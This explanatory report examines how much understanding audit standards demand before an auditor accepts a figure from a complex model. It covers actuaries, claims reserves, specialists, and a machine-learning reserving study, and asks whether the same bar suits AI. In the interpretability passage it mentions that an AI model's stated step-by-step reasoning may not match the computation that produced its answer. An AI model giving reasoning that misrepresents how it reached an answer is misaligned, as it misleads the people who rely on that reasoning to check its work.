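# How much explanation audit standards require before accepting a complex model's output, and whether that bar suits AI

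## What an auditor must establish before accepting a figure

A financial audit is an independent examination of the accounts that a company's management has prepared. It ends in a published opinion on whether those accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the general standard for audits of US public companies, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for the opinion. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence to support an opinion must decline to give one or withdraw from the audit.

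Some figures in a company's accounts are matters of record, such as the cash in its bank account on a given day. Many others are accounting estimates, which rest on assumptions and can't be measured exactly, such as the cost of warranty repairs, the loans that borrowers will fail to repay, and the pensions the company will owe in thirty years. Models produce many of these estimates, and auditors have often had to decide whether to accept a model's output without fully understanding how the model produced it. People who rely on artificial intelligence now face a similar decision, since nobody can yet fully explain how a large AI model arrives at a particular answer.

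### Who sets the standards

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for US audits of public companies and broker-dealers and collects them in its *Auditing Standards*. Congress created the board and gave it this job through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, in response to the collapse of companies like the energy trader Enron, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, writes the standards for most other US audits, including those of private companies.

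Outside the United States, the usual starting point is the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Many countries adopt these standards, some with additions. The IAASB issued its current standard on estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), in October 2018. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issued a British version that December, according to the accountancy institute ICAEW, and the current edition is *ISA (UK) 540* (2025). The Philippine standards council, the AASC, adopted the international standard and reprinted it in *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*.

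### Assurance, materiality and evidence

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as high but not absolute. The auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk to an "appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The standard sets no percentage, so auditors use professional judgment to decide what is low enough.

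Materiality determines which errors matter in an audit. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as having "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information". Under a close equivalent from the AICPA's standards board, reported by CPA Practice Advisor, a misstatement is material if it would influence the judgment of a reasonable user of the accounts. Auditors work with a monetary threshold, but they also weigh the nature of an error. A model's estimate therefore does not have to be exactly right, but it must be close enough that the remaining error would not matter to a reader of the accounts.

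Before accepting a figure, an auditor needs sufficient appropriate evidence. In the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, "sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of misstatement is higher and less when the evidence is better, but adding more poor evidence does not make up for its quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Asking the company's staff is never enough on its own to settle a significant point. Even when a finance director explains a figure fluently, the auditor must find other evidence that supports the explanation and weigh any that contradicts it.

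### Three ways to test an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501* and the IAASB's ISA 540 offer the auditor essentially the same three approaches, alone or in combination:

1. Test the process by which the company made the estimate: its method, its data and its significant assumptions.
2. Develop an independent estimate and compare it with the company's.
3. Examine later events that show how the matter turned out.

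An auditor can even choose a different approach for each assumption behind a single figure, as the guidance in the AASC's reprint allows.

An invented example shows how differently they work. A company sells refurbished phones with a 90-day warranty. On 31 December, its year-end, 40,000 phones are still under warranty, and a forecasting program bought from a supplier estimates that future repairs will cost £126,000. The supplier does not disclose how the program calculates this figure. The auditor has set materiality at £30,000.

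An auditor who tests the process can easily check the sales records and repair invoices that go into the program against original documents, and compare the assumed failure rate with the company's experience. It is harder to judge whether the method suits the accounting rules and the nature of the liability, and whether the program applies the data and assumptions correctly, because the supplier keeps the program's workings secret.

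An independent estimate avoids most of this. From sales and repair records that the auditor has tested, it turns out that in earlier years about 5% of the phones under cover at the year-end came back before the warranty ran out, and that a repair cost £60 on average. The calculation is then

40,000 × 0.05 × £60 = £120,000.

The company's figure is £6,000 higher, a fifth of the materiality threshold. Later events may settle the matter even more simply. The last warranty expires on 31 March, and by the time the auditor signs the report on 10 April, the company has paid £123,000 to repair the 2,050 phones customers returned, within £3,000 of the provision.

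Both tests succeeded, and neither involved examining how the program works. But the auditor has accepted only this year's figure. The program might contain two errors that cancelled out this year and might not next year. If the independent estimate had been £180,000 instead, the two figures would have differed by well over materiality, but the comparison wouldn't have shown which was wrong. The auditor would then have had to look further into the method, the data or the assumptions.

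The example is also an easy case, because the phones are alike, records exist for earlier years, and the outcome is known before the auditor has to sign. A ten-year warranty on a new type of battery would lack most of these advantages. ISA 540 acknowledges that some estimates are resolved only over a long period, so events before the signing date are unlikely to provide enough evidence. Even when the outcome is known in time, PCAOB rules require the auditor to allow for changes in conditions since the measurement date. If the phone company had moved to a more expensive repair shop in February, the £123,000 would partly reflect that decision.

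Independent estimates can also be too imprecise. An auditor often arrives at a range instead of a single number, and the guidance in the AASC's text accepts that a reasonable range may be several times materiality, particularly in banking and insurance. A company's figure can then fall well within the range and still be wrong by an amount that would matter to investors, so the auditor has to pay more attention to whether the accounts disclose the uncertainty properly. The FRC's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026), a response to the IAASB's review of the standard, also relays a concern that when the auditor's estimate reveals an error, management may adopt the auditor's number. The company would then have no estimate of its own for the auditor to check.

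### The understanding that remains compulsory

An auditor who chooses the second or third approach must still understand the company's process. A note in the PCAOB's AS 2501 makes the choice of approach depend on the auditor's understanding of how the company developed the estimate. An auditor who develops an independent estimate must also take that understanding into account, to avoid leaving out a factor that matters. ISA 540 is more detailed, requiring the auditor to learn how management selects and applies its methods, including any models, how it chooses assumptions and data, and how it deals with the uncertainty in the result.

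ISA 540 requires an auditor to understand the process around a model well enough to identify where a material misstatement could arise. The auditor may not need to follow the model's calculations to do this. An auditor who knew that a phone company relied on a supplier's program, fed it three years of repair data and never compared its forecasts with actual repairs would understand a good deal about the risk without examining the program. The FRC reports that some auditors of small and medium-sized companies find even this requirement hard to scale down, and that the extra work may add little to judgments they have already formed.

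The demands are heavier when the auditor does test the process. For complex models, ISA 540 requires the auditor to examine whether the model's design meets the objective of the accounting rules and whether any adjustments to its output are appropriate. The accompanying guidance suggests considering how the company validated the model, which may include checking its theoretical soundness, mathematical integrity and data, and comparing its output with actual transactions. The company does much of this checking itself, and the auditor judges whether it was good enough.

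Auditors don't always do all this. *Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025), by the PCAOB's staff, lists common failings found in inspections of firms that audit smaller companies. Some auditors had tested significant assumptions only by asking management about them or by redoing the arithmetic. Redoing the arithmetic confirms that 40,000 × 0.05 × £60 is £120,000, but it doesn't test whether 5% was a sensible failure rate.

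### Five levels of explanation

The following sections cover cases ranging from pension actuaries to neural networks. To compare them, this report uses its own scale, shown below, of how much the auditor knew about the source of a figure. The scale does not appear in any auditing standard.

| Level | What the auditor has | In the phone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standing of the source | Evidence that whoever produced the figure is competent and sufficiently independent | The supplier has a good record and the company has no influence over it |
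| 2. Description of method and assumptions | An account of what goes into the model, what it assumes and the general technique | A manual explains that the program projects past failure rates by type of phone |
| 3. Outside testing | Checks on inputs and outputs, comparison with another model, and later results | The independent £120,000 and the £123,000 actually paid |
| 4. Inspection of the model's logic | Access to the formulas or code, so that the auditor can follow and rerun them | The auditor reads the program and recalculates the provision |
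| 5. Mechanistic account of the output | An explanation of how the model's internal steps produced this particular figure | The auditor traces the £126,000 back to the calculations and records that produced it |

The levels measure depth of explanation, and a deeper explanation is not always better evidence that a figure is right. For example, the outcomes of forty thousand expired warranties are more convincing evidence than a careful reading of the program that forecast them. An auditor may also combine levels, relying on a supplier's reputation and a published description of its method while testing a sample of its outputs. PCAOB rules for a company's specialist call for a similar combination. The auditor looks at the specialist's qualifications and ties to the company as well as the data, assumptions and methods.

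For a spreadsheet, the last two levels are nearly the same. Anyone who can read its formulas can trace an output back through them, and each step has a reason that a person could state. The two levels differ for neural networks, the technology behind current AI models. A neural network computes its output using a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusted automatically and no programmer chose individually. An auditor with full access could read the code, list every weight and reproduce the output without knowing why the network gave that answer rather than another.

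Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to fill this gap by explaining a network's output through the computations inside it. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for the connections through which one pattern affects another. They then intervene, for instance by suppressing a pattern, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This is more ambitious than a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and identifies the inputs that most influenced it. A post hoc explanation might correctly identify battery age as the main influence on a repair forecast without showing how the network used it. Mechanistic interpretability also differs from a model's stated reasoning, the step-by-step text that many AI models write before or with an answer. The network generates that text as part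 of its output, and the text may not match the computation that produced the answer.

Standard-setters have so far kept to general principles for new technology. In *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), open for comment until 15 December 2026, the IAASB concludes that a principles-based approach will last better than one tied to particular technologies. Its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the end of 2027. In the United States, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* includes plans for staff guidance on companies' and auditors' use of "super intelligence", the board's current term for AI. Until those texts appear, an auditor has to assess a figure from an AI model using the same ideas of risk, relevance and reliability that apply to the phone warranty.

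The best way to judge how much those ideas demand in practice is to look at the models auditors have already had to deal with. The important questions about each model are what level of explanation the standards accepted and which safeguards made up for the missing explanation. Whether the same approach would justify relying on an AI model's reasoning depends largely on whether those safeguards would still work.

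## Actuaries' figures for pensions and insurance claims

Actuaries estimate payments that depend on uncertain events such as deaths, retirements and accidents. These estimates are often the largest liabilities in the accounts of a pension plan or an insurer, and few auditors have the training to produce them. For at least fifty years, auditors have had to decide how much of an actuary's work they need to understand.

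A small pension calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a plan owes a worker $1,000 in thirty years' time. The actuary estimates how much the plan would need to hold today to cover the payment, which depends on the interest the money will earn. At 5% a year, the answer is

$1,000 ÷ 1.05³⁰ = $231.

At 6% it is $174, about a quarter less. A full valuation adds up thousands of such payments, each weighted by the chance that the person is alive to collect it. An auditor can easily check the division, but whether 5% is a sensible rate is a matter of judgment.

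### The 1974 reliance clause

US pension law gives auditors unusually broad permission to accept an actuary's figure. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires most sizeable private pension plans to hire, on behalf of their members, an independent accountant to audit the plan's accounts and an "enrolled" (licensed) actuary to value its obligations. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor § 1023*, the accountant "may rely on the correctness of any actuarial matter certified to" by the actuary, provided the accountant discloses having done so. The clause doesn't require the accountant to understand the calculation. Read literally, it lets the accountant accept the figure based only on the standing of its source, which is level 1 of the scale in the previous section.

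The actuary may likewise rely on the accountant for any accounting matter the audit opinion covers. But a valuation starts from a list of members and their years of service. At a meeting recorded in the Society of Actuaries' *ERISA Update* (1976), Robert Smith, a consulting actuary, argued that if the accountant had not audited those records, actuaries would have to qualify their own statements, because they would be relying on unaudited information from the plan's administrator. Without that qualification, the actuary and the accountant could each rely on the other when nobody had tested the data.

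The accountant had a licensed person's signature instead of an explanation. The Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries, a federal body, grants the licence. In 1976 it proposed requiring three years of pension experience, or half that for someone with five years of responsible actuarial work, along with evidence of general actuarial and pension knowledge. Some actuarial firms did not think the licence was enough. Douglas Borton told the same meeting that all 30 people at his firm who had taken the Joint Board's examination had passed, some after more than one attempt. The firm still let only members of a recognised actuarial body sign its reports.

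The certificate must also include the actuary's opinion that the reported figures are "in the aggregate" reasonably related to the plan's experience and to reasonable expectations, and that they represent the actuary's best estimate. The filed statement must set out the assumptions and methods, justify any change in them, and disclose any event or trend the actuary left out that might materially increase the plan's costs. This gives the reader a description of the method, which is level 2 on the scale. But the words "in the aggregate" allow errors that offset each other, such as an interest rate that is too high and a life expectancy that is too long.

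Actuaries must also obey a code of conduct that limits them to work they are qualified to do and requires them to follow the profession's standards, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' guide *Working With Auditors of Pension and OPEB Plans* (2019). The Joint Board's regulations forbid an enrolled actuary to act under a conflict of interest without fully disclosing it to the plan's trustees, and require the actuary to explain a report further if the trustees reasonably ask.

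The US tax authority (IRS) can fine actuaries for unreasonable assumptions and refer enrolled actuaries to the Joint Board, but the published examples are extreme. *Unreasonable assumptions in actuarial certifications may have consequences*, an IRS notice, covers funds that pay for benefits such as medical care. One actuary had assumed that each member would incur over $500,000 of medical benefits on the first day of retirement, and another had ignored the time value of money. Anyone could see that these assumptions were wrong without understanding a complex model.

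Members of a pension plan may find it harder to get compensation from its actuary. *Pension Actuaries and Fiduciary Responsibility* (Bloom, 2006) describes the Supreme Court case *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993), which arose when Kaiser Steel wound down its steelmaking and encouraged workers to retire early. Members alleged that the plan's actuary had failed to change its assumptions to reflect the extra cost, leaving the plan short of money until it had to end. The court held that the actuary was not liable for damages under ERISA because it had given professional advice and had not taken control of the plan. Actuaries can still face malpractice claims in state courts.

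### Why auditors kept checking

Auditors were reluctant to use the permission from the start. At a panel recorded in the Society of Actuaries' *Professional Relationships with Certified Public Accountants* (1975), the actuary Edward Friend asked why accountants were not relying on the new clause. Donald Trautlein, a partner at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, replied that both professions were still working out their roles under the new law, and that the pension accounts might not include actuarial liabilities. On life insurers, he argued that an auditor gives one opinion on the accounts as a whole and cannot leave out an item as large as the policy reserves. He added that if responsibility were split among several people, they could all miss a problem. Another panellist, Richard Robertson, said that the pressure came mainly from the stock exchange and the Securities and Exchange Commission,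 which would not accept an audit opinion full of exceptions.

If an actuary assumed a 10% interest rate, Trautlein would ask why it was so high, but he would not substitute a rate of his own. The question mattered because, at 10%, a company would need to set aside only $57 today for the $1,000 payment in thirty years. Some accounting firms went further and hired actuaries. Barry Blazer, an actuary at Arthur Young, reviewed the formulas and calculated how the figures would change under the published accounting guide. He said that firms had hired people like him partly for protection against lawsuits.

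Auditors also made checks that actuaries did not. Louis Weinstein, who had once prepared reserves for a life insurance company, told the 1975 panel that he had worked from lists of policy numbers and had never had any tangible evidence that the company insured anybody. The company's internal auditors checked whether the policies were in force, and during an outside audit one of the accounting firm's newer employees often did so.

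The clause became even harder to use in December 1975, when the AICPA's first standard on specialists barred auditors from mentioning a specialist's work in an ordinary unqualified opinion. ERISA allows the reliance only if the auditor does mention it. The U.S. Department of Labor (1985) later confirmed that the clause did not replace an audit. A company had asked why its pension plan needed one when the insurer Prudential certified the assets and an enrolled actuary supplied the liabilities. The department answered that relying on the actuary was discretionary and did not reduce the accountant's duty to examine the plan under normal auditing standards.

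Auditors were equally unwilling to have actuaries rely on them. In a 1991 notice about life insurers, quoted by the American Academy of Actuaries, the AICPA told auditors not to consent when an actuary's opinion named them as vouching for the underlying data. Smith had seen the same risk in pensions.

The clause remains in the law, but auditors' current procedures make little use of it. The AICPA's *Documentation of use of a actuarial report tool* (2022) prompts auditors of pension plans to record the actuary's competence and objectivity, the assumptions, the data on members and their own conclusion. The accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies reports in *Actuarial Considerations for Sponsors of Defined Benefit Plans* that its teams spend significant time auditing members' data and the benefit obligations.

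Large audits often involve two actuaries. One prepares the figures and answers questions, and the other helps the auditor review the figures. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 21* covers both roles in the United States. A reviewer might ask about something that seems obvious, such as which method the actuary used. Accounting rules prescribe the "projected unit credit" method for an employer's pension obligation, but the American Academy of Actuaries points out that for a complicated plan the name alone may not identify which version the actuary used.

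In 2019 the Academy said that auditors mostly tried to understand an actuary's assumptions and often did not reproduce the results. It expected auditors' work to become more rigorous because of a PCAOB amendment that removed wording that made the specialist responsible for the assumptions. The amendment took effect for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

### A claims reserve worked through

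Insurers face a similar problem with claims. A driver injured in December may not claim until March, and the treatment may take years. At each year-end, the insurer has to estimate what it still owes for accidents that have already happened, an amount called the claims reserve. Insurers often calculate it with the chain-ladder method, which assumes that payments for recent accidents will grow in the same proportions as payments for older ones.

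The invented figures below show the total an insurer has paid so far, in millions of pounds, for accidents in each of three years.

| Year of the accidents | Paid by end of first year | Paid by end of second year | Paid by end of third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Year two | 110 | 168 | not yet known |
| Year three | 120 | not yet known | not yet known |

The actuary first calculates how much payments grow from one stage to the next. These ratios are called development factors:

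First to second year: (150 + 168) ÷ (100 + 110) = 1.514

Second to third year: 165 ÷ 150 = 1.10

The actuary then uses them to fill in the missing totals. Accidents in year two should eventually cost 168 × 1.10 = 184.8, of which 16.8 is still to pay. Accidents in year three should cost 120 × 1.514 × 1.10 = 199.9, of which 79.9 is still to pay. If payments for year one are complete, the reserve is 16.8 + 79.9, or about 96.7.

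An auditor can check much of this by comparing the payments with bank records and claim files, confirming that each claim appears under the correct accident year, and redoing the arithmetic. Some of the choices also barely affect the reserve. Taking a simple average of the two first-year ratios, 1.500 and 1.527, instead of combining the payments changes it by only 0.1.

The second factor, however, rests on a single observation. If the actuary has reason to think that 1.20 is more realistic than 1.10, the reserve rises from 96.7 to about 131.7, an increase of 36%. If materiality were 5, that increase would be seven times as large. The reserve also depends on the assumption that payments stop after three years. If every year's claims eventually cost another 5%, the original reserve would rise to about 124.2.

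To answer these questions, the auditor has to consider whether the past is a good guide, which may require information that isn't in the table. For instance, if the insurer started settling claims faster in year three, the 120 would include payments that it used to make later, and the method would overstate the reserve. An auditor might learn this from the claims department or from a rise in the number of closed claims, but not by recalculating the factors.

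Real payment records can be just as ambiguous. *Machine learning improves accounting estimates* (Ding, Lev and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the figures that National Lloyds Insurance Company reported in 2008. For accidents from 1999 to 2002, the company's first-to-second-year factors were between 1.21 and 1.29. They then fell to 1.09 for 2003 and 1.06 for 2004. At the end of 2005, an actuary could have treated the fall as permanent or temporary, with data to support either choice. The factor for 2005 turned out to be 1.20.

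The company's own estimate of the total cost for 2005 also changed, from $24.1 million at first to $20.6 million a year later and $24.6 million by 2008.

### Models the actuary did not build

Every step of a chain-ladder calculation is visible, but actuaries also use models they cannot inspect. For example, a property insurer's actuary may license a hurricane model from a supplier that keeps the code secret. The auditor then relies on an actuary who is relying on the supplier.

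The profession's US standard on modelling, the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 56* (2023), allows actuaries to rely on another party's model even if they have only a limited ability to get information about it or understand its workings, but they must disclose the extent of that reliance. They should also make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of the model's original purpose, how it generally operates, what its results are most sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. Their reports should disclose material limitations and known weaknesses. An actuary could therefore meet the standard without seeing the hurricane model's code, by learning what it was built for and how its results respond to different inputs.

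A separate standard, ASOP 41, covers how actuaries report their findings. Under the version quoted by the American Academy of Actuaries, actuaries should set out their methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for a qualified colleague in the same field, though not necessarily a layperson, to judge whether the work is reasonable. Actuaries also have to disclose when they use an assumption chosen by someone else and can't judge whether it is reasonable.

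Disclosures under these standards show gaps in the actuary's understanding but do not fill them. An auditor who reads that the actuary had limited access to a hurricane model knows where more evidence is needed, and might get it from a rival model or from claims after past storms. Unless someone follows up, the disclosure does not make the figure any more reliable.

### Equitable Life

Britain had a costly example of actuarial work that too few people challenged. Between 1957 and 1988, the Equitable Life Assurance Society, which was owned by its policyholders, sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for converting savings into a yearly income. The guarantee cost little while interest rates were high, but became expensive in the 1990s as rates fell and people lived longer. The society responded by paying a smaller final bonus to policyholders who used the guarantee, which removed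 most of the guarantee's value.

In July 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that this was unlawful. The society faced a bill of about £1.5 billion, failed to find a buyer, and stopped taking new customers in December. In July 2001 it cut the value of its with-profits pension policies by 16%.

Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, investigated for the Treasury and reported in March 2004. The Penrose report found that the society had been weak long before the court case. It had kept almost no reserve for bad years and for long periods had promised policyholders more in bonuses than its assets could support. Penrose mainly blamed the society and treated the regulators' failures as secondary.

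The report also showed that the actuaries' figures faced few checks before they reached the public. Each British life insurer had an appointed actuary, who valued its liabilities and was supposed to warn the regulator of any danger. At Equitable, Roy Ranson held this post from 1982 to 1997 and was also chief executive from 1991. The non-executive directors lacked the skills to question actuarial advice and depended on the executives to explain it.

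The society's auditor, Ernst & Young, gave an opinion on its annual accounts, but in the separate returns that insurers filed with their regulator, the rules let auditors rely on the appointed actuary's certificate for the policy liabilities. This resembled the ERISA clause, except that at Equitable the person responsible for the certificate also ran the company for six years. Equitable later sued Ernst & Young but abandoned the case during the trial in 2005, so the court never decided whether the auditor should have noticed the problem.

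The Treasury then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the actuarial profession. The Morris review, published in March 2005, found weaknesses well beyond one insurer. Actuaries had largely set their own standards, which were often too loose to show whether a piece of work was good enough. Pension trustees and company directors often could not challenge the advice they received, and independent actuaries rarely checked it.

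From the end of 2004, the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, made insurers' boards responsible for the liabilities and abolished the post of appointed actuary. Auditors now had to cover the actuarial figures in the regulatory returns and take advice from an actuary independent of the insurer. In 2006 the FRC took over setting actuarial standards, as Morris had recommended, and its new board later issued rules on data, modelling and reporting. These reforms ensured that a second actuary would examine the figures, without requiring auditors to master actuarial mathematics themselves.

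### How accurate the accepted reserves were

Insurance is a good place to test this kind of trust because insurers eventually learn what the claims cost. US insurers publish their payments for each accident year for a decade, so researchers can compare the first estimate with the outcome. Earlier studies summarised by Ding and colleagues mostly found that insurers set aside too much. Some errors looked deliberate. An insurer can lower its taxable profit by reserving more, and a weak insurer can look healthier by reserving less. One of those studies, Petroni and Beasley (1996), suggested that auditors were not very effective at detecting such errors.

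Ding and colleagues then tested whether a machine-learning model could do better. They collected 32,939 yearly records from US insurers, covering accidents between 1996 and 2008 in five lines of business. They measured the final cost as the total paid over ten years. The model's inputs included premiums, claims already paid, the number of open claims, the insurer's size and local economic conditions. In the main comparison, the inputs excluded the managers' estimates.

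The researchers trained four types of model and reported the best performer in each line, usually a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested the models on accident years 2006, 2007 and 2008, which they had left out of the training. The table shows how far, on average, managers' first estimates were from the final cost, and how the model's typical error compared with the managers' in each test year. A minus sign in the last column means the model was more accurate.

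| Line of business | Managers' average estimate compared with final cost, 1996–2008 | Model's error compared with managers' error, 2006 / 2007 / 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Private car liability | 3% too high | −10% / −11% / −20% |
| Commercial vehicle liability | 5% too low | −4% / −7% / −24% |
| Workers' compensation | 16% too high | −59% / −58% / −27% |
| Commercial multi-peril (several business risks in one policy) | 2% too high | −26% / −16% / +26% |
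| Home and farm | 0.4% too high | +76% / +48% / +43% |

The biggest improvement was in workers' compensation, which covers injuries at work. In 2006 the managers' estimates were off by $18.9 million on average, and the model's by $7.7 million. The gain was much smaller when the researchers combined each insurer's five lines of insurance. The managers' average error was then 2.9% of the insurer's assets, and the model's was 2.6%.

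Managers' incentives may explain part of the model's advantage. Managers' estimates erred higher at insurers that had more tax to save and lower at insurers in financial difficulty. The model's errors showed no such pattern when its inputs excluded the managers' estimates. Adding those estimates usually improved the predictions but brought back a little of the bias.

The comparison gives the model an important advantage because many of the outcomes used to train it were not yet known. All the inputs for the year being predicted were available in time, as Ding and colleagues point out. But the version tested on 2006 had learned from the ten-year cost of accidents in 1996 to 2005. At the end of 2006, insurers had ten years of payments only for accidents in 1996 and 1997, and they would not know the ten-year cost of the 2005 accidents until 2014. This matters most in slow-paying lines like workers'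 compensation, where insurers had paid only 56% of the cost by the end of the year after the accident.

The sample also leaves out insurers that closed before 2017, which may include those with the least accurate reserves. Ding and colleagues say they don't know how far their findings apply to other estimates, such as bad debts and warranties. A fairer test would train the model only on payments known at the time and include insurers that later failed.

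An auditor can learn as much from a model's failures as from its successes. Ding and colleagues published the inputs that most influenced the random forests, but those rankings could not show why managers did so much better than the model on home and farm policies. This line mixes catastrophes, property damage and injuries, which follow different payment patterns, and industry experts suggested that managers could tell them apart while the model could not. Insurers also pay 73% of these claims in the first year, so managers already knew most of the cost.

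In commercial multi-peril insurance, the model's estimates were more accurate than the managers' in 2006 and 2007 but less accurate in 2008. Ding and colleagues suspect that the financial crisis disrupted the usual pattern of payments. An auditor who trusted the model after two good years would have had no warning from its record that 2008 would be different.

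## Specialists and pricing services whose models the auditor cannot open

The US pension law let auditors rely on one profession for one kind of figure. For other matters outside their training, US auditors followed a general rule that began with the AICPA's *Using the work of a specialist* (SAS 11, 1975). SAS 11 defined a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing, and gave actuaries, appraisers, attorneys, engineers and geologists as examples.

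That definition is still in use, but since 2020 auditors of US public companies have had to evaluate a specialist's methods and assumptions, not just understand them. Neither the old rule nor the current one requires auditors to see inside the specialist's model.

### Understanding the method without judging it

The PCAOB's *Amendments to Auditing Standards for Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists* (2018) rewrote the rule on specialists. It dates the original rule, SAS 11, to the early 1970s, slightly too early. Companies then used specialists mainly to value pensions, insurance claims, and oil and mineral reserves. SAS 73 replaced SAS 11 in 1994. In a draft published the year before, the AICPA proposed to clarify what an auditor should do when a specialist's ties to the client might impair the specialist's objectivity. The PCAOB adopted SAS 73 in 2003.

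Under the PCAOB's *Using the Work of a Specialist*, which reproduces SAS 73, the auditor had to consider the specialist's licence, reputation and experience. The auditor also had to understand the specialist's methods and assumptions, test the data given to the specialist, and decide whether the findings supported the figure in the accounts. The reasonableness of the methods and assumptions was "the responsibility of the specialist". The auditor would ordinarily use the findings unless these procedures made them seem "unreasonable in the circumstances".

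Suppose an engineer measures a power company's coal pile at 500,000 cubic metres and assumes a density of 0.9 tonnes per cubic metre, which gives 450,000 tonnes. Under the old rule, the auditor would learn how the engineer did the calculation, check any records the company had supplied, and confirm that the accounts showed 450,000 tonnes. The auditor didn't have to assess whether 0.9 was a sensible density. At 0.8, the pile would hold 50,000 tonnes less, a difference of $5 million if coal costs $100 a tonne.

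The rule was stricter in some situations. If a tie to the client might have affected the specialist's judgement, the auditor had to do more work on the assumptions, methods or findings, or bring in another specialist. Audits of insurers' claims reserves required a specialist who was not an employee or officer of the insurer. A separate standard on fair values required auditors to judge a specialist's assumptions as if they were the company's own.

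SAS 73 kept the ban on mentioning a specialist in an ordinary audit report. One reason, according to the PCAOB text, was that readers might infer that an auditor who mentioned a specialist had done a more thorough audit than one who did not.

In practice, the amount of checking depended largely on the size of the audit firm. The PCAOB found that smaller firms typically asked about the specialist's qualifications and ties to the client but did not assess the methods. Many larger firms employed valuation experts who assessed them. The board's staff examined 74 audits of recently listed companies that inspectors had selected in 2017. Smaller firms had used a company's specialist in eight of their 41 audits, and in four of those eight they had no specialist of their own. Larger firms had used a company's specialist in ten of their 33 audits, and in one of those ten they had no specialist of their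 own. The sample is small and limited to audits selected for inspection, but it fits the board's general account. Inspectors had also found that some auditors did not meet the old rule, for example because they failed to understand the specialist's methods or to test the company's data.

### What the 2018 amendments added

The board adopted the new rule on 20 December 2018. It separates specialists who help a company prepare its accounts from those who help the auditor check them. When auditors use the work of a company's specialist as evidence, they now have to:

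- test the accuracy and completeness of data the company produced, and evaluate the relevance and reliability of data from outside;
- evaluate whether the significant assumptions are reasonable, using information such as accepted practice in the specialist's field, market data and the company's own experience;
- evaluate whether the methods suit the circumstances and the accounting rules.

The auditor of the coal pile would now have to compare the density of 0.9 with something, such as laboratory samples or the weight of coal the power station had burned. But the auditor would not have to repeat the survey or decide whether it met every technical engineering standard.

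Investors' groups had wanted a tougher rule, and many auditors had accepted the need for one. The AFL-CIO (2017), the federation of US trade unions, argued that auditors should evaluate information from a company's specialists the same way as information from anyone else at the company. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2017), which represents firms that audit public companies, supported stronger requirements that varied with the risk. A committee of finance executives at FEI was also supportive but thought some of the wording was vague.

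Other commenters told the PCAOB that auditors might not be qualified to judge another profession's work. They wanted to keep the old rule's statement that an auditor is not expected to have the expertise of another profession. Two commenters worried that auditors would have to redo the specialist's calculations. The board kept the duty to evaluate the specialist's work but removed the word "test" from the requirements, except those concerning the company's own data.

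An auditor who lacks the knowledge to evaluate a specialist's work can bring in a second specialist. The auditor must then review the second specialist's report and check that its conclusions agree with the work done and with the other evidence. This review is less demanding than the review of a company's specialist, because the second specialist doesn't help prepare the accounts. If the second specialist has close ties to the company, the stricter requirements apply.

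Some commenters also asked the board to treat experts in artificial intelligence and blockchain as specialists. The board refused because it regards information technology as a specialised area within accounting and auditing, and it expects auditors to know enough about a company's systems to identify the risks. The rules that let an auditor rely on a geologist therefore don't cover a company's AI engineer.

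The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to approve the change. Its *Order Granting Approval of Amendments to Auditing Standards* (2019) records four comment letters, all generally in favour. The US Chamber of Commerce suggested giving smaller audit firms an extra year. The SEC decided against it, partly because large and small firms often work together on the audit of one multinational company.

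### How much evidence is enough

The new rule requires the auditor to consider four factors but sets no fixed amount of evidence. The table applies these factors to two cases adapted from the PCAOB's examples, with some invented details.

| Factor | The auditor needs more evidence when | Oil engineer | House appraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of material misstatement | The risk is higher | High | Low |
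| Significance of the specialist's work | The auditor's conclusion depends on it more | The estimate affects several parts of the accounts | Each appraisal supports one small loan |
| Specialist's knowledge, skill and ability | The specialist is less capable | Experienced | Qualified |
| Company's ability to influence the specialist | The company has more influence | Pay depends on earnings, and the engineer reports to the finance chief | Independent firms |

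The oil engineer's work needs strong evidence. Suppose the engineer expects a field to yield 2 million barrels, which will sell for $60 each and cost $45 each to produce. Leaving out tax and the time before the money arrives, the field is worth

2 million × ($60 − $45) = $30 million.

If production costs $50 a barrel instead of $45, an 11% increase, the field is worth $20 million, a third less. The auditor should concentrate on assumptions like this, which matter most to the result and which management could most easily influence. The auditor might compare the $45 with recent invoices, and the engineer's earlier forecasts with the barrels the company later sold, and would probably also want another engineer's opinion.

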